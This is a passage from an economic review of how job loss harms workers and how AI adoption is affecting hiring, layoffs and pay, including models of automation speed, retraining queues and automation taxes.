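Here p is man i's chance of dying in year t, D equals 1 if he has already lost his job in a mass layoff, and x includes the level and stability of his earlier pay. Because p is small, β is close to the percentage increase in the risk of death.

Men's risk of death was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after the job loss, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. If the increase lasts for life, a man who loses his job at 40 can expect to live 1.0 to 1.5 fewer years. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age had little or no lasting increase, perhaps because they could soon claim a pension and public health insurance.

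These are large relative increases in a small risk. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 other men. That is about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 displaced men over the seven years, before adjusting for other differences between the groups.

Employers might have laid off men who were already less healthy, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms. After adjusting for the share of men who lost their jobs, they found long-run effects of a similar size.

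Lower pay could account for much of the long-run increase in the risk of death. In these data, men with 10% lower average pay had about a 5% higher risk of death. The layoffs reduced long-run earnings by 15 to 20%, which would imply a 7.5 to 10% higher risk, or 50 to 75% of the total effect. This estimate assumes that low pay itself causes the extra deaths, but men who became depressed after a layoff, for example, might both earn less and die sooner.

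If earnings are part of the cause, workers who lose a job to AI but soon find another at similar pay should face a smaller risk than the Pennsylvania men did. Sullivan and von Wachter say their results may overstate the average effect because those men lost long-held jobs in a severe regional slump. They could not study women because too few held such stable jobs.

The pattern has since appeared in Denmark. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a study of Danish plant closures in which the risk of death was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and 11% higher twenty years later. Denmark has universal health care, so losing employer health insurance can't be the only reason job loss raises the risk of death.

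Results vary across the other Nordic countries. Sullivan and von Wachter cite studies that found extra deaths among Swedish men for up to four years after job loss, a somewhat higher risk in Norway, and no effect in Finland. A higher risk of death in the first few years is therefore fairly well established, though not universal. Of these places, only Pennsylvania and Denmark have evidence of the twenty-year effect.

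### Depression and divorce

Unemployment harms mental health in many countries. According to Chan and colleagues, studies that follow the same people over time, and studies of layoffs and plant closures, show that it worsens mental health and lowers life satisfaction. The harm is greater than the lost income alone would explain, and it grows the longer people are out of work. Their day-to-day mood may change much less, because they spend more time on leisure and less on work they didn't enjoy.

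The effect of job loss on depression seems to depend on where people live and how much wealth they have. *Job loss, wealth and depression during the Great Recession in the USA and Europe* (Riumallo-Herl, Basu and colleagues, 2014) used surveys of people aged 50 to 64. Depressive symptoms rose by about 5% after a job loss in the United States and about 3% in Europe. Among people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed, the rise was clear in the United States but not in Europe. Symptoms were worst among Americans with little wealth, which fits the evidence that savings protect a family's spending.

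Findings also differ within Europe. Sullivan and von Wachter cite one study that found job loss damaged the mental health of Austrian men and another that found no such effect in Denmark. But the later study of Danish plant closures found more hospital stays and deaths from mental illness, as well as more suicides. National policy can't explain conflicting results from the same country, so some of the disagreement must come from differences in the people or outcomes studied or the methods used.

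Researchers disagree about whether the harm to mental health continues after someone finds work. Chan and colleagues report that a recent US study challenged the idea of lasting psychological damage, while a German study using the same methods found effects at least five years after people returned to work. A forecast should include worse mental health during unemployment, but treat harm that continues into the next job as uncertain.

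Charles and Stephens (2004), in *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce*, found that US couples were more likely to divorce after one of them was laid off, but not after one lost a job in a plant closure. A layoff may lead a partner to doubt the worker's prospects more than a closure does, because a closure affects everyone at the plant. Employers may also be more likely to lay off people whose marriages are already in difficulty.

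In Sweden, closures did seem to matter. Eliason (2012), in *Lost jobs, broken marriages*, estimated that a husband's job loss in a workplace closure raised the risk of divorce by 13% over twelve years. The estimate for wives was similar but could have been due to chance. If 20 out of 100 couples would have divorced anyway, a 13% increase means two or three more divorces. (Goldman's finding that young displaced workers were less likely to be married doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't separate divorces from marriages that never took place.)

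### Do children earn less later?

The best-known evidence of harm to children comes from Canada. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) compared sons whose fathers lost jobs when firms closed in 1982 with sons whose fathers had earned similar amounts and kept their jobs. As adults, the sons of displaced fathers earned about 9% less a year and were more likely to receive unemployment benefits and social assistance.

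Most of this effect came from children in the poorest families. That is plausible, because these families are the least able to keep up their spending, and moving to a cheaper neighbourhood or a parent's stress could also affect a child's schooling.

Later US research found much smaller effects. In *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*, Hilger (2016) used tax records covering 7 million fathers' layoffs to compare children whose fathers were laid off before the children reached college age with children whose fathers were laid off afterward. The layoffs greatly reduced family income but only slightly reduced college attendance and early-career earnings. Hilger also argues that studies of firm closures can exaggerate the harm because the families of workers at closing firms already differ from other families.

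In *Job losses and child outcomes*, Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage (2008) found that Norwegian fathers earned less after losing their jobs, but their children did not earn less later on. Norway's public support may have protected these children. US families receive less support, so the small US effects are harder to explain that way. They suggest that differences in method between the studies account for at least part of the gap with the Canadian results.

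Hilger's comparison is better suited to measuring the effect on teenagers of a father's job loss just before college. It can't measure harm to much younger children, or harm that is the same whether the job loss comes before or after college age. For most families, a forecast should therefore assume a small effect on children's later earnings, and treat the Canadian 9% as possible for children whose parents had low incomes before the job loss.

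## Does AI reduce work through layoffs, fewer hires or lower pay?

So far, AI seems to have reduced work mainly by making it harder for young people to get hired, though other causes could explain part of the decline in their hiring. Studies with data through late 2025 or mid-2026 find no broad rise in layoffs in AI-exposed US occupations, and the effects on pay look small.

Household forecasts need to distinguish between layoffs, fewer hires and lower pay. The long-run earnings losses of 15 to 25% in the displacement research are for people who lost a job they had held for years. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous salary to measure a loss against, and usually hasn't worked long enough to claim unemployment benefits. Someone whose pay stagnates keeps their job and seniority, but may lose a little every year without being counted as displaced.

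### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US evidence on hiring comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the same ADP clients every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It ranks occupations by how much a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up their tasks, and divides them into fifths.

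Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths. It grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, about 89 remained in 2026, and there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew about 10% in the two most exposed fifths.

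Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell only about 2%, so the 19% doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs or are unemployed. Many who would have taken jobs in more exposed occupations probably work in less exposed ones, or at firms outside the sample.

Hiring explains the gap better than departures do. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Over the same period, hiring rates for young workers in the two groups of occupations diverged.

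How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with its help. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Working with Claude's help had no clear link to young workers' employment and a small positive link to employment among people over 40.

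### How much of the gap is due to AI?

In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they can't yet answer this definitively. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. But other researchers, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern. Three of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's own results are also reasons for caution.

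Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. The adjusted estimates are better if graduates' prospects worsened for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the unadjusted estimates are better.

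Exposed occupations were also already falling behind other occupations before ChatGPT's release. They gained about 13 points on other occupations by mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 left young workers in exposed occupations below their 2018–19 position. A return to pre-pandemic levels should have ended in late 2022, so it can't explain the later decline.

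The third problem is the most serious for a national forecast. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure is indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most for education, health and public administration. The ADP result is reasonable evidence about a graduate looking for office work in finance or software, but it doesn't justify applying the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

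### Have layoffs risen?

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, looked for a rise in layoffs and a fall in job postings across about 85 groups of occupations. Their model is:

yₒₜ = αₒ + δₜ + β(Dₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

Here y is the outcome for occupation group o in month t, such as the share of its workers who become unemployed. As in the regression for earnings losses, α and δ remove lasting differences between groups and changes over time that all groups share. D is the occupation's exposure to AI, or the share of its workers predicted to use AI based on that exposure. Post equals 1 from December 2022 onwards, and ε is chance variation. β, the estimate of interest, measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

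Each additional 10 percentage points of predicted AI use was associated with 2.7% fewer job postings and a 0.14 percentage point increase in the share of workers becoming unemployed each month. Both results could easily be due to chance. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers fear more job loss than AI has caused so far, since the average US worker in their survey put their chance of losing a job to AI within two years at 20%.

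These results rule out a collapse but not a sizeable effect. The monthly rate of job loss is normally about 1.1%, and the margin of error includes a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points, or about a third.

The result for postings also depends on the measure of exposure. When Hartley and colleagues used a measure based largely on how people use Claude, postings fell by a statistically significant 11% for each 10 points of predicted use. They distrust this estimate because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI appear to cause cuts those firms would have made anyway. The objection is fair, but their preferred measure rates what AI could do in theory, so it may miss the occupations where employers have adopted it.

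*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) groups claims by the occupation people select when they apply for unemployment benefits. Workers from the most AI-exposed quarter of occupations made 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in the statewide share through May 2026.

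Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by over 50%. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which probably explains much of the 2023 peak. This explains less convincingly why claims were still high three years later, but Hyman and colleagues can't attribute those claims to AI without knowing which employers had adopted it.

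Benefit claims also miss many job losses. Nearly 75% of unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits in 2022, according to official figures that Fortune reports. Some find work quickly, some aren't eligible, and some don't know they're eligible. Younger workers are especially unlikely to claim.

### How hiring can fall without a wave of layoffs

An occupation shrinks when fewer people join it than leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, and each year 150 leave and are all replaced. If employers start hiring only 120 people a year, the occupation loses 30 jobs in the first year without any layoffs. Most of the people affected will be young, because they are the ones applying for first jobs.

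Reduced hiring of young workers has little effect on an occupation's total employment. If 22-to-25-year-olds hold 8% of the jobs, a 19% shortfall among them lowers the total by about 1.5%. It doesn't produce unemployment claims either, because people who were never hired haven't lost a job. The job postings that Hartley and colleagues analysed combine openings at every level of experience, and they end in February 2025, sixteen months before the ADP data do.

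The payroll and claims studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. They still differ in that exposed graduates in California made more benefit claims, while young workers in exposed occupations in the ADP data became less likely to leave their employers. Differences in age and place may explain this. Departures from a payroll also include people who quit, and workers quit less when few firms are hiring, so a fall in quits could hide a rise in layoffs.

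Chinese competition and long-run occupational decline also reduced jobs mainly through fewer hires. If AI follows the same pattern, counts of displaced workers will understate its effect on young people, and experienced workers will face less risk than the total number of lost jobs implies.

### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

Employers increasingly name AI when they announce job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks announced cuts and the reasons employers give. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) gives 54,694 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's count, puts the figure for the same months of 2026 at 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts.

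According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), total announced cuts fell 41% to 692,510 over the same period. If AI were adding to the usual layoffs, we might expect the total to rise, although it also reflects unrelated changes such as the 92% drop in government cuts. Some employers may be giving AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

Employers have reasons to misstate why they cut jobs. One company may tell investors that it is becoming more efficient rather than admit that its sales are weak. Another may avoid mentioning AI because it fears a backlash from staff or customers. The count also leaves out firms that stop hiring without announcing it, although reduced hiring is the channel with the strongest evidence.

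Announced cuts are also plans, and some extend over years. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. It could do part of this by not replacing people who leave. CME Group (2026) warns that the count doesn't separate cuts by when they are due. A few large companies can also swing the monthly figures. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, at most about 1,300 in October, and 20,992 in November.

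Some layoffs attributed to AI clearly happen. Hyman and colleagues examined six large employers that announced AI-driven layoffs, and found that benefit claims jumped in the week the cuts were due. Roughly 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks. This is good evidence that claims data can detect such layoffs, but it can't confirm that AI caused them, because the researchers relied on company statements and press coverage to identify AI's role.

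### Has AI lowered pay?

The best evidence so far comes from Danish data that show both who uses AI and what they earn. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. They linked the answers to monthly pay records up to December 2024 and compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't.

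After adjusting for earlier differences in earnings, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said that AI hadn't affected their pay.

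A 2% pay cut would still be $1,000 a year for someone earning $50,000, so the study rules out a large average cut but not one that a family would notice. The comparison could also miss a fall in pay across a whole occupation, because AI users and non-users would both earn less. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, partly because the eleven occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed at 20%.

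Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in US payroll data, with little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among workers of every age who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear link to exposure. The data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some exposed occupations. Employers are also slow to cut wages, so the effect on pay could come later than the effect on hiring.

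The Danish study is also the strongest challenge to blaming AI for the fall in entry-level hiring. Young workers' share of employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption by employers could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6 points.

I don't think that settles the question for 2026. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, in which case hiring would fall before they adopted it. AI systems have also become far more capable since the Danish records ended.

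### What does it cost to miss a good first job?

People who start work in a recession offer the closest available comparison for reduced hiring. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed male college graduates in Canada. Those who graduated when unemployment was 5 percentage points higher earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

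For a graduate who would otherwise have earned $50,000 a year, the loss is $4,500 in the first year and roughly $22,500 over the decade, assuming the loss shrinks steadily and ignoring pay growth. The ten-year total is a little under half a year's pay, compared with the average of 1.7 years' pay that US men lost after a mass layoff.

The Canadian graduates began at lower-paying employers and caught up largely by moving to better ones. Those with the weakest prospects moved more slowly, and some never fully caught up. *Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2019) studied people in the United States, at every level of education, who started work between 1976 and 2015. It also found lasting losses, which were larger for non-white workers and for people who hadn't finished high school. Public support made up for only part of these losses.

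The recession estimates could overstate the effect of AI on a typical young person. A recession reduces openings almost everywhere, but employment of young workers in occupations less exposed to AI has grown since 2022. National unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so it has not risen by anything close to the 5 points in the Canadian example.

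They could also understate the loss for someone who trained for an exposed occupation. The 9% is an average over everyone who graduated in a bad year, including people who found good jobs straight away. More importantly, graduates recover from a recession because employers start hiring again. If AI permanently removes junior posts in law or software, the better jobs that earlier graduates moved into may no longer be open to people without experience in a junior post. A forecast for such a graduate could start from a 9% loss that fades over ten years, but should include a case in which it doesn't fade.

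## Does slower automation do less harm?

Slower automation probably does less harm to people who already have jobs. More of them can retire or change occupation before their jobs disappear, and those who are laid off compete with fewer others for vacancies and training. How much this matters depends on how many displaced workers an economy can move into new jobs each year, which nobody has measured. But slower automation also postpones the gains from the technology.

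### What extra time can and can't do

Ordinary turnover can shrink an occupation without layoffs, but it takes years. In a model of US routine jobs such as clerical and production work, Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, assume that 2% of workers retire each year and are replaced by young people who start in other jobs. They estimate that another 2.7% a year moved out of the jobs that technology was taking over. At the combined rate of 4.7% a year, about half of the workers in an affected job would leave it within 14.6 years, the slow adoption period in Levy Yeyati's model, but only 19% would leave within 4.4 years, the fast adoption period. In the Swedish records, 29% of workers were still in their 1985 occupation 28 years later, which implies a similar departure rate of about 4.4% a year.

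Young people can also choose different work, but this takes even longer. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods when new technology increased demand for certain US occupations. After 1900, factory innovations drew in older and younger men at similar rates. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised relative pay within a decade in the occupations that used them most, but relative employment in those occupations didn't rise until after 2000. Nearly all of that growth came from younger workers.

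Adão and colleagues attribute the difference largely to skills. Factory jobs in 1900 involved tasks much like those in other jobs of the time, whereas the computer-intensive jobs of 1980 did not, so experienced workers found it hard to switch to them. If the jobs that grow because of AI are also unlike the ones it eliminates, new entrants will have to do most of the adjusting. The computer-era response took about twenty years to begin, so even a 14.6-year transition could end before a similar response starts.

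A long decline can also harm workers by keeping them in occupations that have no future. Low-paid US factory workers hurt by competition from Chinese imports often moved to other manufacturing industries, where they faced it again. In Germany, the displaced workers with the largest losses moved less at first but then had to move repeatedly.

Workers can lose a lot even when their jobs decline slowly. US routine jobs declined over decades, yet Lehr and Restrepo, using an earlier study's survey data, found that the incomes of people who held these jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less by 2007 than those of comparable workers. This is much larger than the 2 to 5% of career earnings that Swedish workers lost in declining occupations, although the American figure is the gap in 2007 and the Swedish one is an average over 28 years.

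Slowing an occupation's decline could discourage workers from leaving it by holding up their pay. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the best policy still slows automation at first but withdraws the help sooner.

### What happens when displaced workers have to queue

Levy Yeyati models one way faster automation does harm. Displaced workers need instructors, training places, credentials and advice to get back to work, and an economy can't expand these quickly. If too many people need them at once, everyone waits longer and some give up.

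In this calculation, AI eventually takes over 35% of all labour tasks along an S-shaped adoption curve, and employers have already automated 10% of those tasks at the start. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 ÷ κ years, where κ is the adoption speed. That is about 14.6 years on the slow path (κ = 0.30) and 4.4 years on the fast path (κ = 1). Displacement peaks at 2.625% of the workforce a year on the slow path (0.35 × 0.30 ÷ 4) and 8.75% on the fast path (0.35 × 1 ÷ 4).

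The 7.4 million US workers displaced in 2023–25 amount to roughly 1.5% of the labour force a year. Even the slow path would therefore be a severe shock if its displacement came on top of the usual amount.

Displaced workers then join a queue. If the queue contains a share U of the workforce, the number who return to work each year is:

M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U ÷ Z))

Z is the most people the economy can place in a year. The 1.26 is the rate at which people finish retraining and find work when there is no queue, which implies an average of about nine and a half months. In the main scenario, Z equals the slow path's peak of 2.625% of the workforce. The formula then gives these waiting times if the queue stays the same length and nobody drops out:

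| People in the queue, as a share of the workforce | Return to work per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Doubling the share of people waiting for work from 5% to 10% barely increases the number who return to work, so almost all the extra people remain without a job.

The last step is the choice to leave the labour force. Workers in the queue occasionally get the chance to retire or claim a disability benefit, and they take it if it is worth more than staying. The value of staying depends on how long the wait is and how much the next job will pay. A fast transition lowers that value because it lengthens the queue and because many people finish retraining at the same time, which pushes down pay in the jobs they move into.

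On the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave for good, compared with 26% on the fast path. Both paths displace 315 out of every 1,000 workers in total, so about 25 leave for good on the slow path and 82 on the fast path.

Each extra layoff also harms other people in the queue. At the slow path's peak, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, about the same as the cost of that worker's own transition (1.22 years). If the same layoff happens five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years, but an employer who doesn't pay these costs has no reason to wait.

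The model may understate the benefit of slower automation because it assumes that every automated job displaces a worker and that no one retires before being displaced. Halfway through adoption, 17.5% of the workforce still holds jobs that AI will take over. If 4.7% of these workers left each year and employers didn't replace them, peak displacement would fall by about 31% on the slow path but only 9% on the fast path.

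### How large a gain would justify the faster path?

Both paths end at the same level of productivity, but the fast one gets there sooner. The adoption curves imply that the extra output along the way equals about six years of the full gain. If AI eventually raises output per worker by 9.4%, the highest of the outside estimates that Levy Yeyati considers, choosing the slow path means giving up more than half a year's output before discounting.

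The break-even gain is the rise in productivity at which the benefit of arriving early exactly covers the extra harm to workers:

break-even gain = extra cost of the faster transition ÷ value of getting each unit of gain sooner

If only market output is counted, the break-even gain is 12.0%. People who leave the labour force account for 8.1 percentage points of this, and time spent in the queue accounts for 3.8 (the parts don't sum to 12.0 because of rounding).

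Time outside work has some value too, because people can rest, care for relatives or do things for themselves. The welfare calculation puts this at 58% of the earnings given up by people who leave for good, so only 42% of the 8.1 points counts as a loss:

0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8 = 7.2%

The highest outside estimate, 9.4%, would therefore justify the faster path when measured by welfare but not by market output. The other two, 4.1% and 1.4%, would not justify it by either measure. The 4.1% and 9.4% estimates come from a 2024 OECD study of AI's effect over ten years. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the true gain could well be larger. But more capable AI may also take over more than 35% of tasks, which would raise the break-even gain. Measured in welfare, that gain rises to 9.9% if AI takes over 45% of tasks and falls to 3.8% if it takes over 25%.

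Retraining capacity changes the answer about as much:

| Most people the economy can place per year, as a share of the workforce | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The break-even gain falls again at the lowest capacities because slowing automation prevents less harm there. When capacity is 1.31%, 24% of displaced workers leave the labour force even on the slow path, compared with 45% on the fast one. At still lower capacities, so many leave at either speed that slowing down makes less difference. A government that slows automation without expanding the routes back to work may therefore prevent little harm.

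### Which numbers are measured?

The inputs that matter most are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks eventually automated | 35% | Assumed |
| Most people the economy can place per year | 2.625% of the workforce | Assumed, and varied as above |
| Rate of return to work without a queue | 1.26 a year | US records of federally funded training |
| Share who leave the labour force on the slow path | 8% | January 2024 survey of US displaced workers |
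| How strongly people respond to better prospects | 10 more weeks of benefits cut the monthly chance of leaving by 0.5 percentage points | US data for 2007–11, plus an assumption that a quarter of departures are lasting |
| Value of time outside work | 58% of pay | Experiment with US job applicants |

Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the slow path would reproduce the 8%, so only the rise to 26% is a result. The survey is also a snapshot, and some of the people it counts as having left may since have gone back to work. The rate was 4% among people aged 20 to 34 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67, but the model gives everyone the same exit rule. A faster transition would probably push out older workers first, which the 26% average can't show.

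The capacity figure covers every route back to work, including finding a job without training. In the year to mid-2025, the main federal programme trained only 37,119 dislocated workers, its term for people who have lost jobs through layoffs and closures. That is less than 1% of the more than 4 million people who would make up 2.625% of the workforce. The model doesn't test whether retraining works.

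The assumptions about pay are also rather pessimistic. In the main version, cheaper production in automated industries creates no extra demand for workers elsewhere. By the model's formula, pay in the jobs that take in displaced workers ends up about 22% lower on the slow path. But the break-even welfare gain is still 7.7 to 8.0% when those jobs can absorb people more easily, so the case for slower adoption doesn't depend on this assumption.

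### Should governments slow automation down?

Another reason to automate slowly is that some families have little savings. In the model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), displaced workers' income falls and later recovers. They can't borrow against the recovery, so they cut their spending sharply in the early years. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate, because they weigh current profits against future profits at the market interest rate.

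Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the best policy is a temporary tax on automation. It starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The policy is worth 0.80% of lifetime spending to workers whose jobs are automated, but it costs other workers 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

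This gain is small and sensitive to the details of the model, since an earlier draft by Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4%. The gain also depends on income recovering, because someone whose pay never recovers has no future raise to borrow against. The argument is therefore strongest for families whose income falls sharply but temporarily, whereas displacement research finds that much of the loss lasts.

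Automation in this model is also much slower than what people fear from AI. Even without the tax, it takes 16 years to reach the halfway point, while Levy Yeyati's slow path goes from 10% to 50% in about seven. The 0.20% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a government could gain by slowing a much faster transition.

Lehr and Restrepo also favour a temporary tax, but for a different reason. An extra dollar matters more to someone whose occupation is collapsing than to someone whose pay is rising, so it can be worth giving up a little output to protect the wages of workers in collapsing occupations. For US routine jobs, they calculate a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10% between 1985 and 1995, then falling gradually to 1% in 2020 at the earliest. The tax would be unnecessary if the government could identify the affected workers and pay them directly.

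But they find no benefit from slowing technological progress itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, and two machines can each do one worker's job, one for $49,000 and the other for $30,000. A 5% tax on machines raises the first machine's cost to $51,450, so the employer keeps the worker, and the economy forgoes a saving of only $1,000. The employer still buys the second machine and saves $18,500 after paying $1,500 in tax, which the government can give to displaced workers. If neither machine had been invented yet, the economy would forgo both savings, a total of $21,000, and there would be no tax revenue.

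A tax therefore mostly delays automation that is barely worth doing, while a general delay also holds back the most useful automation. A pause in developing better AI models would be much closer to a general delay. Lehr and Restrepo's result covers only the effects on workers and consumers, so it doesn't show whether there are other reasons for a pause.

Another drawback of delay, according to Adão and colleagues, is that when workers adjust slowly, the gains from new technology take longer to arrive and go mostly to future generations. Making it easier for experienced workers to change occupations would reduce the harm without giving up those gains.

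### Do firms automate more than is good for them?

Firms may also automate too much because they share the sales lost when laid-off workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes an industry with N identical firms. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in labour costs but bears only 1/N of the lost sales, because the loss is spread over all N firms.

The model can be written as:

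share of jobs each firm automates = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

share that would maximise the industry's total profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the spending the industry loses per displaced worker, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. The lost spending ℓ equals λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of the wage that new jobs and benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products.

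This example uses a wage of $50,000 and otherwise the model's own illustrative values. AI does the job for $15,000, which saves $35,000. If η is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, each displaced worker spends $17,500 less on the industry's products. With seven firms, each firm loses $2,500 of that spending. If k is $50,000, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, while the industry as a whole would earn the most at 35%.

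No firm gains by holding back on automation alone, because it would give up the savings and still lose sales when its rivals cut jobs. The problem is worse with more firms and disappears under a monopoly. The model's remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the loss to other firms, which is $15,000 in this example.

The result reverses if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. If η is 1.2, each of them earns $60,000 after the job loss and spends $5,000 more on the industry's products. Each firm gets only a seventh of that benefit, so it automates 71% of its jobs when 80% would be best for the industry, and a subsidy would be the right policy. Past mass layoffs suggest that η is usually below 1, but it can rise over time as people find better work, and any automation tax should shrink as it does.

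This argument is a weaker guide to policy than the queueing one. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, although letting them spend some only narrows the gap. It also measures income and profit in dollars, so it leaves out part of what households gain when AI makes goods cheaper. It covers only one period, so it shows how much firms might over-automate but not how fast they should automate. If the trap were already operating on a large scale, we would expect profits to fall in competitive industries that were cutting many jobs, but the paper acknowledges that there has been too little displacement so far to test this.

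Who receives the gains from automation may matter as much as who loses sales. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models the long run. Automation lowers the income and spending of low-skilled workers in one scenario and raises total output and spending in another. Higher productivity alone doesn't determine which happens.

### How fast are firms adopting AI?

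Surveys of US firms suggest a speed between Levy Yeyati's two paths. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. If adoption is near the bottom of an S-curve that ends with every firm using AI, this growth implies a κ of a little under 0.6, and the share would take about eight years to rise from 10% to 90%.

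Firms' plans point to a similar speed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that the share should reach 22% within six months. This implies a κ of about 0.5, or roughly nine years from 10% to 90%. The two estimates need separate calculations because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from asking about AI in producing goods or services to asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

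Adoption may since have been a little slower than firms expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Poleg's chart of the same survey shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used it in August. Most firms are small, so the overall share was probably still not far above a fifth.

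AI use is more widespread among workers than these figures suggest. Large firms adopt AI sooner, so the firms that used it at the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41% of workers were already using generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, for their jobs.

None of these surveys measures how many tasks AI has taken over, which is what adoption means in Levy Yeyati's model. A firm counts as a user if one department drafts emails with a chatbot, and the firm may take years to reorganise work so that fewer people are needed. Displacement could therefore start later than the surveys suggest. It could also be more sudden if many firms that already use AI begin to rely on more capable systems at about the same time.

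## How much lost income did unemployment benefits and other cash support replace?

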